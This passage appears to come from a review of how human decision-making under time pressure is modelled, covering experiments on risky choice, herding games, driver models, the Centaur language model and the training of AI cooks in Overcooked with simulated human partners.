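A lower boundary makes choices noisier, but in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) found that time pressure had a more complicated effect than simply making people more erratic. They asked 99 people to choose repeatedly among four options with unknown average payoffs, a task known as a four-armed bandit after the slot machine. Each person played 40 rounds of 20 choices. In some rounds they had unlimited time, and in others they had 400 milliseconds per choice and earned nothing for a late one.

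In this task, a person has to balance taking the option that looks best against exploring options that might be better. Wu and colleagues modelled the balance by giving each option a score and applying the exponential rule from noisy rationality to the scores:

score = α × (m + b × u) + γ × r

Here m is the payoff the person should expect from an option, given what they have seen, and u is the remaining uncertainty about that payoff. The number b is a bonus for trying uncertain options. The term r is 1 for the option chosen last time and 0 for the others, so γ measures the tendency to repeat a choice.

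Time pressure changed all three numbers:

| Quantity | Unlimited time | 400 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to value, α | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| Bonus for uncertainty, b | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Pull towards repetition, γ | 1.58 | 1.91 |

If all four options were otherwise equal, a person with these values of γ would repeat the last choice 62% of the time with unlimited time and 69% under pressure, compared with 25% for someone with no tendency to repeat. In the recorded choices, the odds of a repeat were 1.40 times as high under pressure (95% interval 1.22 to 1.58). Participants with unlimited time tended to try uncertain options around the third choice of a round, but this early exploration almost vanished under the time limit.

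Choices became slightly less varied, although the drop in α alone would have made them more varied. Hurried participants were more likely to stick with an option even after it had paid badly, and they earned less overall. A human proxy that represents haste only by lowering β would therefore mispredict a hurried partner in a way that matters for coordination, because its errors would be scattered, whereas people under pressure often repeat the same error.

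Wu and colleagues also fitted an accumulation model in which each option gathers evidence separately and the first to reach a threshold wins. Under time pressure, thresholds were about half a standard deviation lower, and evidence built up about 0.7 standard deviations faster. This fits with Rafiei and Rahnev's finding that pressure changes more than caution. People's parameters in the two conditions were strongly correlated, so someone's unhurried choices should still help predict how that person compares with others under pressure.

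The experiment can't show whether pressure also harmed learning, because the model assumed people updated their expectations the same way in both conditions. The payoffs were always positive, so the results may not apply to choices where a mistake causes harm.

### Why the findings on risk conflict

Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, tested whether time pressure makes people take more risks. They gave 38 students one, two or three seconds to choose between a small and a large bet, and the students chose the large bet most often under the one-second limit. In the procedure they describe, however, the large bet was on the right of the screen and all the students were right-handed, so the result could reflect a tendency to press the right-hand key when hurried rather than a taste for risk.

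Other experiments found that time pressure made people more cautious about possible losses. *Tempus Fugit* reports this effect, but no effect on choices between possible gains. Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, had predicted that pressure would make people take more risks with losses, but their 40 participants chose the risky option in 32% of loss problems under pressure and 38% without it. For gains, pressure raised risky choices from 34% to 40%, though a difference of that size could be chance.

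Part of the confusion comes from the measure. Imagine someone who picks the riskier of two gambles 36% of the time when unhurried and 40% of the time under pressure. There are several ways this could happen:

- **Noisier choice.** The person's taste for risk is unchanged, but they now guess on 29% of trials. Guessing gives 50% risky choices, which pulls the average up to 40%.
- **Changed preference.** The person chooses as consistently as before but minds risk less.
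- **Changed strategy.** The person stops weighing all the payoffs and probabilities and, for instance, just compares the largest prizes.

Noise can also produce the opposite result. Someone who normally takes the risky gamble 64% of the time would look more cautious if time pressure made them guess, because guessing would move that rate closer to 50%. Whether pressure seems to encourage risk can therefore depend on which gambles the experimenter used.

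Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, tried to separate these explanations. In their first experiment, 43 people chose between pairs of gambles with either 2 or 30 seconds per choice. In the second, 60 people each had a short limit based on their own practice times, averaging about 4 seconds. Under the short limits, risky choices rose from 36% to 40% in the first experiment and from 34% to 38% in the second.

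The researchers modelled the value of a gamble as its average payoff plus a personal weight times the spread of its payoffs. A negative weight meant the person disliked risk. A separate number measured how noisily the person compared the values of the two gambles. A change in risk preference would shift choices towards the safe or the risky gamble, whereas extra noise would bring the rate of choosing the risky gamble closer to 50%, whether that gamble was very attractive or very unattractive.

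The results suggest that time pressure made choices noisier. Under pressure, the estimated noise rose from 0.15 to 0.32 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the second, while the weight on risk barely changed. The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better regardless of a person's taste for risk, so a change in taste can't explain choosing the worse one. People chose the worse gamble more often under pressure. When it was also the riskier one, they chose it 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% when they had 30 seconds.

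The evidence for a change of strategy was weaker. Under time pressure, the share of participants the model classified as using simple rules rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, although the second increase was statistically uncertain. Most of these people seemed to compare the lowest payoffs first. That rule usually favours the safer gamble, so it is unlikely to explain why risky choices became more common.

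Noise doesn't explain every effect of time pressure, though, because guessing can move a percentage towards 50% but not away from it or past it. Under time pressure, the share of risky choices made by Wegier and Spaniol's participants fell from 38% to 32%. *Stochastic representation decision theory*, a paper on how people represent gambles, discusses an earlier experiment in which time pressure raised low-risk choices from less than half to more than half.

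In the drift-diffusion model, a head start towards one option can reverse a person's most frequent choice under time pressure, even if their evaluation of the options stays the same. Suppose the evidence favours the risky gamble with a drift of 0.5, but the accumulated evidence starts 0.2 of the way towards a safe boundary at distance 1. The person takes the safe gamble 36% of the time. If the person halves both boundaries but keeps the same starting point, the head start has a larger effect and safe choices rise to 59%.

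In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020) gave some participants lotteries in which the safe option was usually more attractive, and others lotteries in which the risky option was. Time pressure led participants to choose the safe option more often, which the researchers interpret as a natural default toward safety. Participants also increasingly favored the type of option they had been choosing most, with or without time pressure. Long experiments can therefore create habits that an analyst might mistake for stable preferences.

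Discarding late responses can bias the results of time-pressure experiments. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2019) found large differences in how well people cope with time pressure, and these differences were related to cognitive ability. The responses that remain after late ones are discarded therefore come disproportionately from people who cope well. In that study, ignoring this selection would have led to a very different assessment of performance under pressure. Late responses also matter for an AI teammate because a partner who moves too late can be in the way, for example when the teammate is carrying a pan across a shared kitchen.

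Evidence about what people look at more clearly supports the idea that they change strategy under time pressure. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017), a review of response-time research, describes three common adaptations: people gather less information, gather it faster, and compare options on selected features instead of evaluating each option as a whole. In one-shot games, time pressure also made people rely more on simple rules such as level-1 reasoning, in which a player assumes the partner chooses at random. A hurried cook may therefore stop anticipating what the robot expects.

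Most of these risk experiments told people the payoffs and odds in advance. In Wegier and Spaniol's second experiment, 49 people instead learned about the gambles by sampling their outcomes, and time pressure had no detectable effect on risk taking. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But people in a kitchen also learn the risks from experience, so results from gambles with stated odds may not predict their behaviour well.

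### Slow execution and poor insight in Tetris

Choosing between gambles takes one key press, but in a more active task, a person can know the right move and still fail to make it in time. In *The Need for Speed?*, Sibert and Rahman (2025) call this a failure of execution. They distinguish it from a failure of insight, in which the person carries out the intended move but doesn't realise that a better one exists.

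One study examined Tetris, a video game in which players steer falling shapes into a pile and clear rows by filling them. Clearing several rows at once earns more points but takes planning. The shapes fall faster as the game goes on. They take 16 seconds to reach the bottom at level 1, but 2 seconds at level 9 and a third of a second at level 29.

Sibert and Rahman sorted 515 players into eight skill groups and measured three things for each group: the delay before the first key press, the average time between presses, and the number of unnecessary presses. They then trained one artificial player for each group. The artificial player ranked every possible position for a shape and took the best one it could reach in time, using

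time needed = first delay + time per press × (necessary presses + extra presses)

By these figures, a move that requires four presses would take a player in the weakest group 5.9 seconds and one in the strongest group 0.8 seconds. At level 9, only the slower player would have to give up that move.

In each generation of training, 100 candidate players with different priorities each played a game, and the ten highest scorers determined where the search continued. If speed were the main difference between novices and experts, an artificial player with a novice's speed should play like a novice.

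The artificial players' scores were roughly similar to human scores. Slower artificial players scored less, and scores rose with skill much as they did for people. But people needed fewer shapes to reach a similar score, and they often chose different moves. The artificial player's top-rated move matched the human move 60% of the time in the strongest group and 17% in the weakest. Including moves it rated nearly as good raised these figures to 95% and 40%. As people improved, they shifted gradually towards clearing several rows at once, whereas the artificial players switched abruptly around the middle of the skill range.

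Sibert and Rahman conclude that weak players most often lack insight, because limiting an artificial player's speed didn't reproduce weak players' choices. This is plausible but not conclusive. The time limit seldom ruled out the preferred move, especially for the faster artificial players, so it could have only a small effect on how they learned to rate moves. They could also evaluate more than 30 positions without using any of the available time, which no person can do. The method also can't be used to determine whether a particular bad move resulted from slow movement or poor judgement.

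The experiment matters for building human proxies because a capable agent given human reaction times can score close to a person and still make quite different decisions. An AI teammate trained with such a proxy would learn to expect a partner who is slow but always knows what to do.

### Experts who recognise what to do

In laboratory tasks, people usually choose one option from a set they are given. Experienced people in emergencies may not see their situation as a choice among options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult, non-routine incident from start to finish, and the interviewers then went back through it to identify points where the commander could have acted differently.

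The researchers found 156 decision points. In more than 80% of them, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. The researchers called this process recognition-primed decision making. They found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of the decision points. The central claim of recognition-primed decision making, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first.

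In a later talk, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) added that about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute and that a typical fire changed about five times. Commanders evaluated one option at a time. If they saw a problem with the first, they could move on to another without ranking the two.

These interviews have weaknesses. The commanders were recalling events that were often months old, and people have limited access to their own thinking. The researchers also inferred many of the alternatives themselves, since the officers rarely felt they were choosing between options. But the interviewers first looked for signs of deliberate comparison and turned to other explanations only when they found none, so they are less likely to have prompted the main result.

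Recognition may be compatible with the drift-diffusion model. Recognising a type of fire may itself involve accumulating evidence, and a person can't report a process that takes a fraction of a second. The two kinds of research also use different time scales. Wu and colleagues allowed 400 milliseconds, while a commander with 40 seconds has a hundred times as long. The interviews are, however, evidence against modelling an expert as someone who scores a list of actions and picks one with some noise. To predict a fire commander's decisions, an observer would need to know what kind of fire the commander thinks it is. A commander who misreads the fire may make a series of related mistakes, because each action would be sensible for the kind of fire the commander has in mind.

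### When the evidence changes direction

Hundreds of repeated choices let researchers estimate noise and caution separately. But in most laboratory tasks, the evidence is steady within a trial, and one choice doesn't change the next problem. In a kitchen, a colleague carrying a pan can change direction while the cook is still deciding which way the colleague is going. Suppose the cook decides once the evidence for either direction reaches 1, and evidence for "left" builds up at a rate of 1 per second. After 0.4 seconds the colleague turns right, and evidence for "right" starts building up at the same rate. Ignoring noise, the cook needs 0.4 seconds to cancel the old evidence and another second to decide on "right". Someone who first looked up at the moment of the turn would need only one second.

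One remedy is a leak, which makes older evidence fade from the total. This helps when the situation has changed, but it only discards useful information when the evidence is steady. Experiments with steady evidence therefore reveal little about how quickly people forget, or how quickly they should. Bontje and colleagues found that models of road users often let the drift change from moment to moment, and that several include a leak.

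Waiting also has different consequences in a dynamic task. In the laboratory, a late response usually forfeits the payoff for one trial and doesn't affect the next. If the cook waits, the pot may boil over, the colleague may stop or choose another route, and the original choice may no longer exist. Whether people then lower their decision boundaries, repeat an old action or freeze depends on how they expect the situation to develop. An experimenter can't learn those expectations from a choice that stays the same until someone presses a key.

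## Models fitted to recorded behaviour in moving tasks

Researchers can study how people act while a situation develops by recording them in a moving task, fitting a model to what they did, and testing the model on recordings outside its training data. How much the test shows depends on whether those recordings cover new people and situations or ones already in the training data.

### Predicting the next target in a herding game

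In one herding game, two players at a large touch screen each steer a virtual herder and try to drive four cows into an area in the middle. The cows wander at random and move away from any herder that comes close. Each player has to keep deciding which cow to chase, and a good decision depends partly on which cow the other player is chasing. In *Predicting and understanding human action decisions during skillful joint-action*, Auletta, Kallen and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict these decisions.

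The data were 40 successful games by ten pairs of novices and 48 by three pairs of experts, all from an earlier study that the experts had co-written. A research assistant replayed the games and marked which cow, if any, each player was driving at each moment.

The networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry information forward from one moment to the next. Each prediction used one second of play, divided into 25 snapshots of 48 numbers each. The numbers described the distances and angles between the herders, the cows and the central area, and how each herder and cow was moving. The networks predicted which of the four cows, or none, the player would be driving 640 or 1,280 milliseconds later. Players took about half a second on average to move from one cow to another, so the 1,280-millisecond predictions were usually made before the player visibly moved towards the new cow.

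| Training data | Test data | Accuracy at 640 ms | Accuracy at 1,280 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Novices | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Experts | Experts | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Novices | Experts | 57.7% | 58.1% |
| Experts | Novices | 40.7% | 37.7% |

Players stayed with the same cow in 69% of the expert samples, so a model could often be right by predicting no change. Auletta and colleagues therefore trained the networks on equal numbers of samples with and without a change of cow. Accuracy stayed above 92% even on test sets in which the player switched cows in every sample.

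The forecasts hardly got worse as they reached further ahead, and in additional tests accuracy was still above 95% at 2.56 seconds. This is odd, because the cows move at random, which should make a player's later choices harder to predict. One possible reason is overlap between the training and test data. The researchers drew training samples at random and tested on samples left over, and two samples taken 40 milliseconds apart share 24 of their 25 snapshots. If one such sample was used for training and the other for testing, a network could score well because it had been trained on nearly the same moment.

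Auletta and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy between groups to expertise, but it could also reflect the change to unfamiliar players. With only three expert pairs, a few people's habits could look like expertise. Testing the novice network on new novices would help to separate the two explanations. The lower scores, which they describe as near chance, were still above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so each network had learned something that applied to the other group.

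The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Distances between herders and cows ranked near the top for both groups. The most important input for experts was always the cows' distance from the other player, while for novices it was more often the cows' distance from the novice. Experts seem to leave a cow alone when their partner is better placed to take it. The results on the cows' direction of movement are less clear, because the paper describes it as more important for experts but reports a higher ranking for novices.

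SHAP explains the network's predictions, which may not be based on the information the player used. The novice network, for instance, gave some weight to the player's own speed. Auletta and colleagues suspect that speed merely indicated when a novice was moving from one cow to another.

The recordings also leave out unsuccessful games. Each novice pair played about eight of these, compared with the four games included in the data, so most of what novices did was missing from the networks' training data. An AI partner would also need to predict what people do in unsuccessful games, where prediction is probably more urgent.

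### When a simple rule is enough

A neural network may be unnecessary if people follow a rule that researchers can write down. bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task*, looked for one in a version of the game with a single player, who saw the field from ground level. Three cows stood still until the player came within 10 metres. The researchers tried to predict the order in which people would collect them, and the best policy had three parts:

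1. Start with the cow that is closest in angle, measured from the centre of the containment area.
2. Continue with the cow closest in angle to the last one.
3. If two cows lie in almost the same direction from the centre (within about 19 degrees), fetch the farther one first and collect the nearer one on the way back.

This policy predicted the whole order in 78.8% of 378 games. Three cows can be ordered in six ways, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. With new participants and layouts designed to distinguish the policy from its closest alternatives, it still predicted the whole order in 71.7% of games.

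The policy did much worse, at 35%, in the layouts that tested the third part. People differed on how close two cows had to be to count as a group. Most switched somewhere between 15 and 25 degrees, but the policy used one cut-off for everyone. Fitting a separate cut-off for each player might correct some of these errors.

The researchers also tested the policy in closed loop, combining it with equations for steering and letting a simulated herder play whole games. On average, 97% of its path lay in the parts of the field that players used most, compared with 93% of a player's own path. The steering matched people less closely on speed. In single-cow games not used in the fitting, the simulated herder took 35 seconds on average, compared with 25 for people.

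A simple rule probably does well here because the cows stay put, so a plan made at the start remains good, and because there is no partner to plan around. In the two-player game, the cows drift and a partner may take one, so the player has to choose repeatedly. Even there, earlier researchers had modelled players with a short rule, in which each player takes the cow farthest from the containment area among those closer to them than to their partner. The distances in that rule are among the inputs that most influenced Auletta and colleagues' networks.

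These results don't show that a network beats a rule. The 79% score is for a complete sequence of three choices, while the 95% score is for one choice at one moment, which the player has often already made by then. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues say a direct comparison is in progress.

### Evidence that grows as a gap closes

The herding models predict what a person will do, but in traffic the timing often matters more. Bontje and colleagues' 2026 review covers 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to braking, crossing, overtaking, steering and similar behaviour. The drift depends on different cues in different tasks, usually the time until the next car arrives for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, and looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view, for a driver who may have to brake.

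The image of a car of width w at distance d grows at a rate of about wv/d² when the gap closes at speed v, so halving the distance makes the evidence four times as strong. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the rate is 0.005 radians per second at 60 metres, 0.02 at 30 metres and 0.08 at 15 metres.

Some models use v/d instead, which is 1 divided by the time left before impact. Suppose the closing speed is constant, there is no noise, and the driver brakes once the accumulated evidence reaches 0.5. The driver then reacts after 39% of the time that was available at the start. Two simpler rules behave quite differently:

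| Time to impact at the start | Fixed delay of 1.5 s | Brake when 3 s remain | Accumulate evidence to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Brakes after 1.5 s | Brakes after 2 s | Brakes after 2 s |
| 2 s | Brakes after 1.5 s | Brakes at once | Brakes after 0.8 s |

A fixed delay leaves the driver in the urgent case only half a second, while a fixed threshold has the driver react instantly. With accumulation, the driver reacts faster when the danger develops faster, but never instantly.

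Real emergencies follow this general pattern. In recordings of rear-end collisions and near misses, drivers' response times varied with how fast the danger built up. Bontje and colleagues call this support indirect because neither of the two publications on these events fitted an accumulation model to the observed responses.

Seven publications compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. The one that favoured the threshold, a study of pedestrians, took its accumulation parameters from earlier work without refitting them, which may have put the accumulation model at a disadvantage. Of the five that favoured accumulation, two analyse the same data and the other three share an author, so their results are not fully independent.

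### Where accumulation gains little

A model can describe the timing of a response well and still be no better than other models at predicting the rest of the behaviour. In one braking study, an accumulation model fitted better than a looming-threshold model, but a statistical regression did better than both. A model of emergency manoeuvres avoided more simulated collisions than conventional driver models but was no better at predicting whether people would brake or steer. Another model was better than data-driven models at predicting road users' paths, but not at predicting their decisions.

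Researchers also disagree about which parts a model needs. In one overtaking study, a boundary that falls as time runs out seemed useful, but the researchers had tried no alternative. A year later, largely the same team found that a fixed boundary fitted the same data about as well. In three related braking models, the estimated effect of seeing brake lights ranged from none to large. Brake lights usually come on just as the car ahead starts to loom, so the two effects are hard to separate using data from ordinary traffic.

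Of the 21 publications that estimated parameters from their data, 14 fitted a single set to all participants together, so their models describe an average person. If one driver brakes after 0.6 seconds and another after 1.4, a pooled model could predict 1.0 for both, and a robot or car that relied on it would be wrong about each of them. This matters for an AI teammate, which works with one person at a time, and for safety tests that use a single simulated driver as a benchmark.

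Only 10 of the 28 publications tested a model on data that had not been used to fit it. Four used held-back observations, four used a new experimental condition, and three used an independent data set, with one publication doing two of these. Bontje and colleagues also report that 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with their review. The review supports making response time depend on how a situation develops, but it gives much less reason to trust a particular set of parameters for new drivers on a new road.

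### Learning a driver's goals from lane changes

Some self-driving cars plan using a model of how nearby drivers will respond to the car's movements. *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) rebuilds one such model and tests it on drone recordings of German motorways.

In the model, a driver has four goals: keeping a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road, and keeping away from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights on these goals that best explain a recorded lane change. A simulated driver with the same weights then starts from the same position and chooses the actions that score best over the next fifth of a second.

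The test favoured the simulated drivers, because each one faced the same lane change it had learned from and was given the future path of every other car. Even so, only 40.2% changed lane as the person had done, while 26.7% hit another car, 18.1% stayed in their lane and 15.0% left the road. The human drivers had all changed lane without hitting a car or leaving the road.

These percentages cover 3,279 lane changes out of 5,581, because the learning procedure failed on the rest. With the failures included, the model reproduced the right manoeuvre in 24% of cases. When it did change lane, it left an average gap of 0.85 seconds to the car ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for people.

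Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the goal of keeping away from other cars. The model penalises closeness whatever the cars' speeds, which misrepresents what drivers value. A person who sensibly overtakes by moving into a gap in the left lane gets close to the cars there, and the model can fit this behaviour only by giving little weight to avoiding collisions. With that low weight, the simulated driver has no incentive to enter the busier lane and runs into the slower car ahead.

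More recordings would therefore help only a little, because changing the weights can't fix a badly defined goal. Siebinga and colleagues suggest defining the collision goal by the time left before impact, a measure many of the accumulation models also use. The very short planning horizon is another likely cause. The benefit of pulling out behind slow traffic to pass a truck comes many seconds later, so a driver who looks only 0.2 seconds ahead would never do it. The result is strong evidence against this model, but a better-designed one might still be able to learn from the same data.

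Siebinga and colleagues first checked which manoeuvre the model made and only then how closely the details matched. An average distance error could look small even when a simulated car drifts into its neighbour, because the car may be only a metre or two from the path the person took.

### One model for 160 experiments

Each of these models covers a single task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many tasks with Centaur, the language model that had beaten its developers' estimated ceiling. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then added a small number of new parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, and trained these to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done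 so far.

They tested Centaur on participants outside the training data and then on experiments that differed more and more from the familiar ones. The scores are log losses, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
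| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A log loss of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, and 0.56 means 57%. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, which could pick up a participant's habits from their earlier choices. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everyone, although psychologists usually fit them to each participant.

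Centaur doesn't output response times, so Binz and colleagues measured its uncertainty about each choice and used that in a regression fitted to nearly four million response times. They reasoned that people take longer when more answers are likely. The regression explained 87% of the variation in response times using Centaur's uncertainty and 77% using that of the specialised models. Both figures include variation explained by adjusting for groups in the data, so Centaur's uncertainty alone accounts for less than 87%. A robot couldn't use this method to predict how a deadline would change a cook's choice, because the method calculates response times from choice probabilities that have already been calculated.

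### What Centaur's critics found

Some critics doubt that Centaur follows the task at all. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports that an earlier study removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted choices much better than specialised models. On four tasks, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions entirely or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and on two it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices.

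Centaur did worse in all these conditions than with the original text, so it made some use of the missing information. Relying on patterns in people's earlier choices is also a reasonable way to predict them, since people do repeat themselves. But a model that does this can go wrong when the task changes. If a head chef announces that all the pans now go on the left, the model will keep predicting the right. Liu and Ding want developers to test such models on unusual inputs, though they don't reject the general approach.

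Science (2025) reported another criticism, that Centaur could recall more digits and react faster than people can. *A model without a theory*, a commentary on *Centaur*, objects that the model lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition, and adds that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. An AI teammate may not need to explain its partner's behaviour, but it does need a model of that behaviour that includes human constraints, because limited memory and speed cause many of the mistakes people make in a hurry.

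Two papers also directly disagree about how Centaur behaves when it makes its own choices. Binz and colleagues ran it on a task in which people choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* used the same task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce the standard human pattern of exploring more when more choices remain.

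Average scores can match even when the sequences of choices differ, which may explain part of the conflict. The same critics also ran Centaur on the slot-machine task in which the odds reverse, and in some runs it never switched. They used a simulated learner as their standard. The original Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting the learner's next choice, but its own behaviour was more like the learner's. Training a model to predict the next human action can therefore make its own behaviour less realistic.

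None of these tests involves a situation that changes while the participant decides. Binz and colleagues chose experiments that they could put into words without losing much, and they acknowledge that this biases the collection against other kinds. One second of the herding game takes 1,200 numbers to describe, and Centaur's transcripts were limited to about 32,800 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Even at one token per number, 27 seconds of herding would fill a transcript. Good results on written choices are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict people who must act quickly, such as a cook with a hot pan and one second to move.

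### People beside a machine that wasn't there

All these recordings show how people behaved with human partners. A machine may move in ways that none of those partners did, which puts the person in situations that are missing from the data. The person may also respond differently to the same movement because a machine made it. Recording people with more varied human partners can fill some of the gap in situations, but it can't show how much people's responses change when the partner is a machine.

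A model can learn the wrong cause from even a very regular pattern. Suppose recordings from a kitchen show that whenever someone walks quickly towards a cook, the cook steps aside. A robot trained on them might learn that walking quickly makes cooks step aside. But perhaps people sped up only after they had caught the cook's eye and seen that the cook was making room. If the recordings contain positions but no glances, they fit both explanations. If the robot has learned the wrong one, it would discover this when it walked quickly towards a cook who hadn't seen it and the cook didn't step aside.

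This problem is especially likely with the herding experts, because their partner's position was the best clue to their next target. A machine partner that divided the field differently would change that clue, and perhaps how much the expert trusted it. The traffic research has a similar gap. Bontje and colleagues left out studies of drivers who share control with automation or take over from it, so their conclusions concern people who control their own movements.

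In earlier research described by bin Kamruddin and colleagues, artificial herders that had learned to choose targets by trial and error did better in simulation than herders that followed a simple rule. But people performed better when working with the rule-following herders, and preferred them as partners.

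## Training AI teammates against simulated people

Developers who train an AI agent with a human proxy usually aim for zero-shot coordination, meaning that the agent can work with a partner it has never practised with. Researchers disagree about what makes a good practice partner, especially about whether building one requires human data.

### A cloned cook as a practice partner

Carroll and colleagues ran their 2019 experiment in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

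The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to settle on a direction around a loop. Asymmetric Advantages puts different equipment closer to each cook. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a good team passes onions over a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

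The researchers recorded pairs of people playing online. After removing unfinished and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 left for each kitchen, and about 16 for most. They divided these games at random into two sets and used behaviour cloning to train a model on each. The AI cook practised with one clone, and the other was kept for testing, so the cook couldn't score well just by learning its practice partner's quirks.

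Each clone was a small neural network that took in 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the cook, and output a probability for each of the six actions. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

The AI cook learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score. When it practised with a competent clone from the start, it often left all the cooking to the clone. In four of the kitchens, it therefore trained first with copies of itself, a method called self-play, and the clone gradually replaced the copies.

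In simulation, cooks trained only by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test clone. The cook that had practised with a different clone did far better with the test clone, coming closer to the score of a reference cook trained with the test clone itself.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one AI cook. That cook was either trained by self-play, taken from a population of three AI cooks that had trained together, or the clone-trained cook. Teams with the clone-trained cook scored highest overall. They outscored teams with either alternative in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the others.

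The advantage was smaller than in simulation and partly depended on which games were included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, largely because the players seemed to be testing the AI cook's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games restored, the clone-trained cook still clearly beat the population-trained cook. Its lead over the self-play cook became less certain, since chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time.

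### Where the clone fell short

The clone-trained cook had no clear advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where two clones playing together scored well below an average human pair. Carroll and colleagues think that practice with these clones gave the AI cook the wrong expectations about people.

A clone of this kind also can't adapt, because it gives each action the same probability in a given situation however its partner has behaved. The test clone therefore couldn't learn to work around an inflexible AI cook as real players did, which probably made self-play look worse in simulation than it was with people. An AI cook that trains with such a clone has no chance to learn that its partner can change.

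A single clone may also miss much of the variety among people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the players in Carroll and colleagues' recordings by each player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. In the three kitchens it examined, the clones' games covered only part of the human range. An AI cook that practised with these clones might never meet a partner who delivers every soup.

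Small errors in a clone can matter a lot if the AI cook relies on it completely. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner, a program that searches for the best sequence of moves given a model of its partner. It did well when it had an exact copy of the test clone. When it planned with the other clone, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Both chose their actions without randomness, which made the loop harder to escape.

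### Partners with different habits and skills

If one clone is too narrow, a developer can use many partners instead, and they don't have to come from human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called fictitious co-play, which has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random numbers that each starts from.
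2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, which gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent as the best response to them, meaning the policy that scores highest with the whole set.

The separate training runs produce different habits. When two cooks meet in a corridor, for instance, one agent may always pass on the left and another on the right. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners. Because all 96 partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

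Teams did much better when training had included the early copies. With a cloned human as the test partner, they delivered 10.6 soups per game with the early copies in training and 4.7 without them. With an untrained partner that acted more or less at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. The second result is less surprising, because the method includes practice with untrained partners.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mix of AI cooks. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups overall, and people preferred it to every other agent, including a clone-trained cook. It moved more than the other agents in most kitchens, probably because it got blocked less often. It also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

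An agent halfway through training is quite unlike a human beginner. It may have mastered the route to the pot without learning what to do with a dish, which most people would know after reading the instructions. The method's success therefore suggests that practice partners can be useful without closely resembling people, as long as they differ enough from one another.

### New partners from a generative model

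Even 96 partners are a small sample of the ways to run a kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that trains a model that can produce unlimited new partners.

The model has two parts. An encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, which works as a code for the player's style. A decoder takes the code and everything that has happened so far, and gives the probability of the player's next action:

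p(next action | z, history)

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises codes that stray far from a standard bell curve, so a random draw from that curve usually decodes into a plausible partner, often one that blends the styles of several recorded players. The AI cook plays each game with a partner decoded from a new draw and uses reinforcement learning to learn to score well with all of them.

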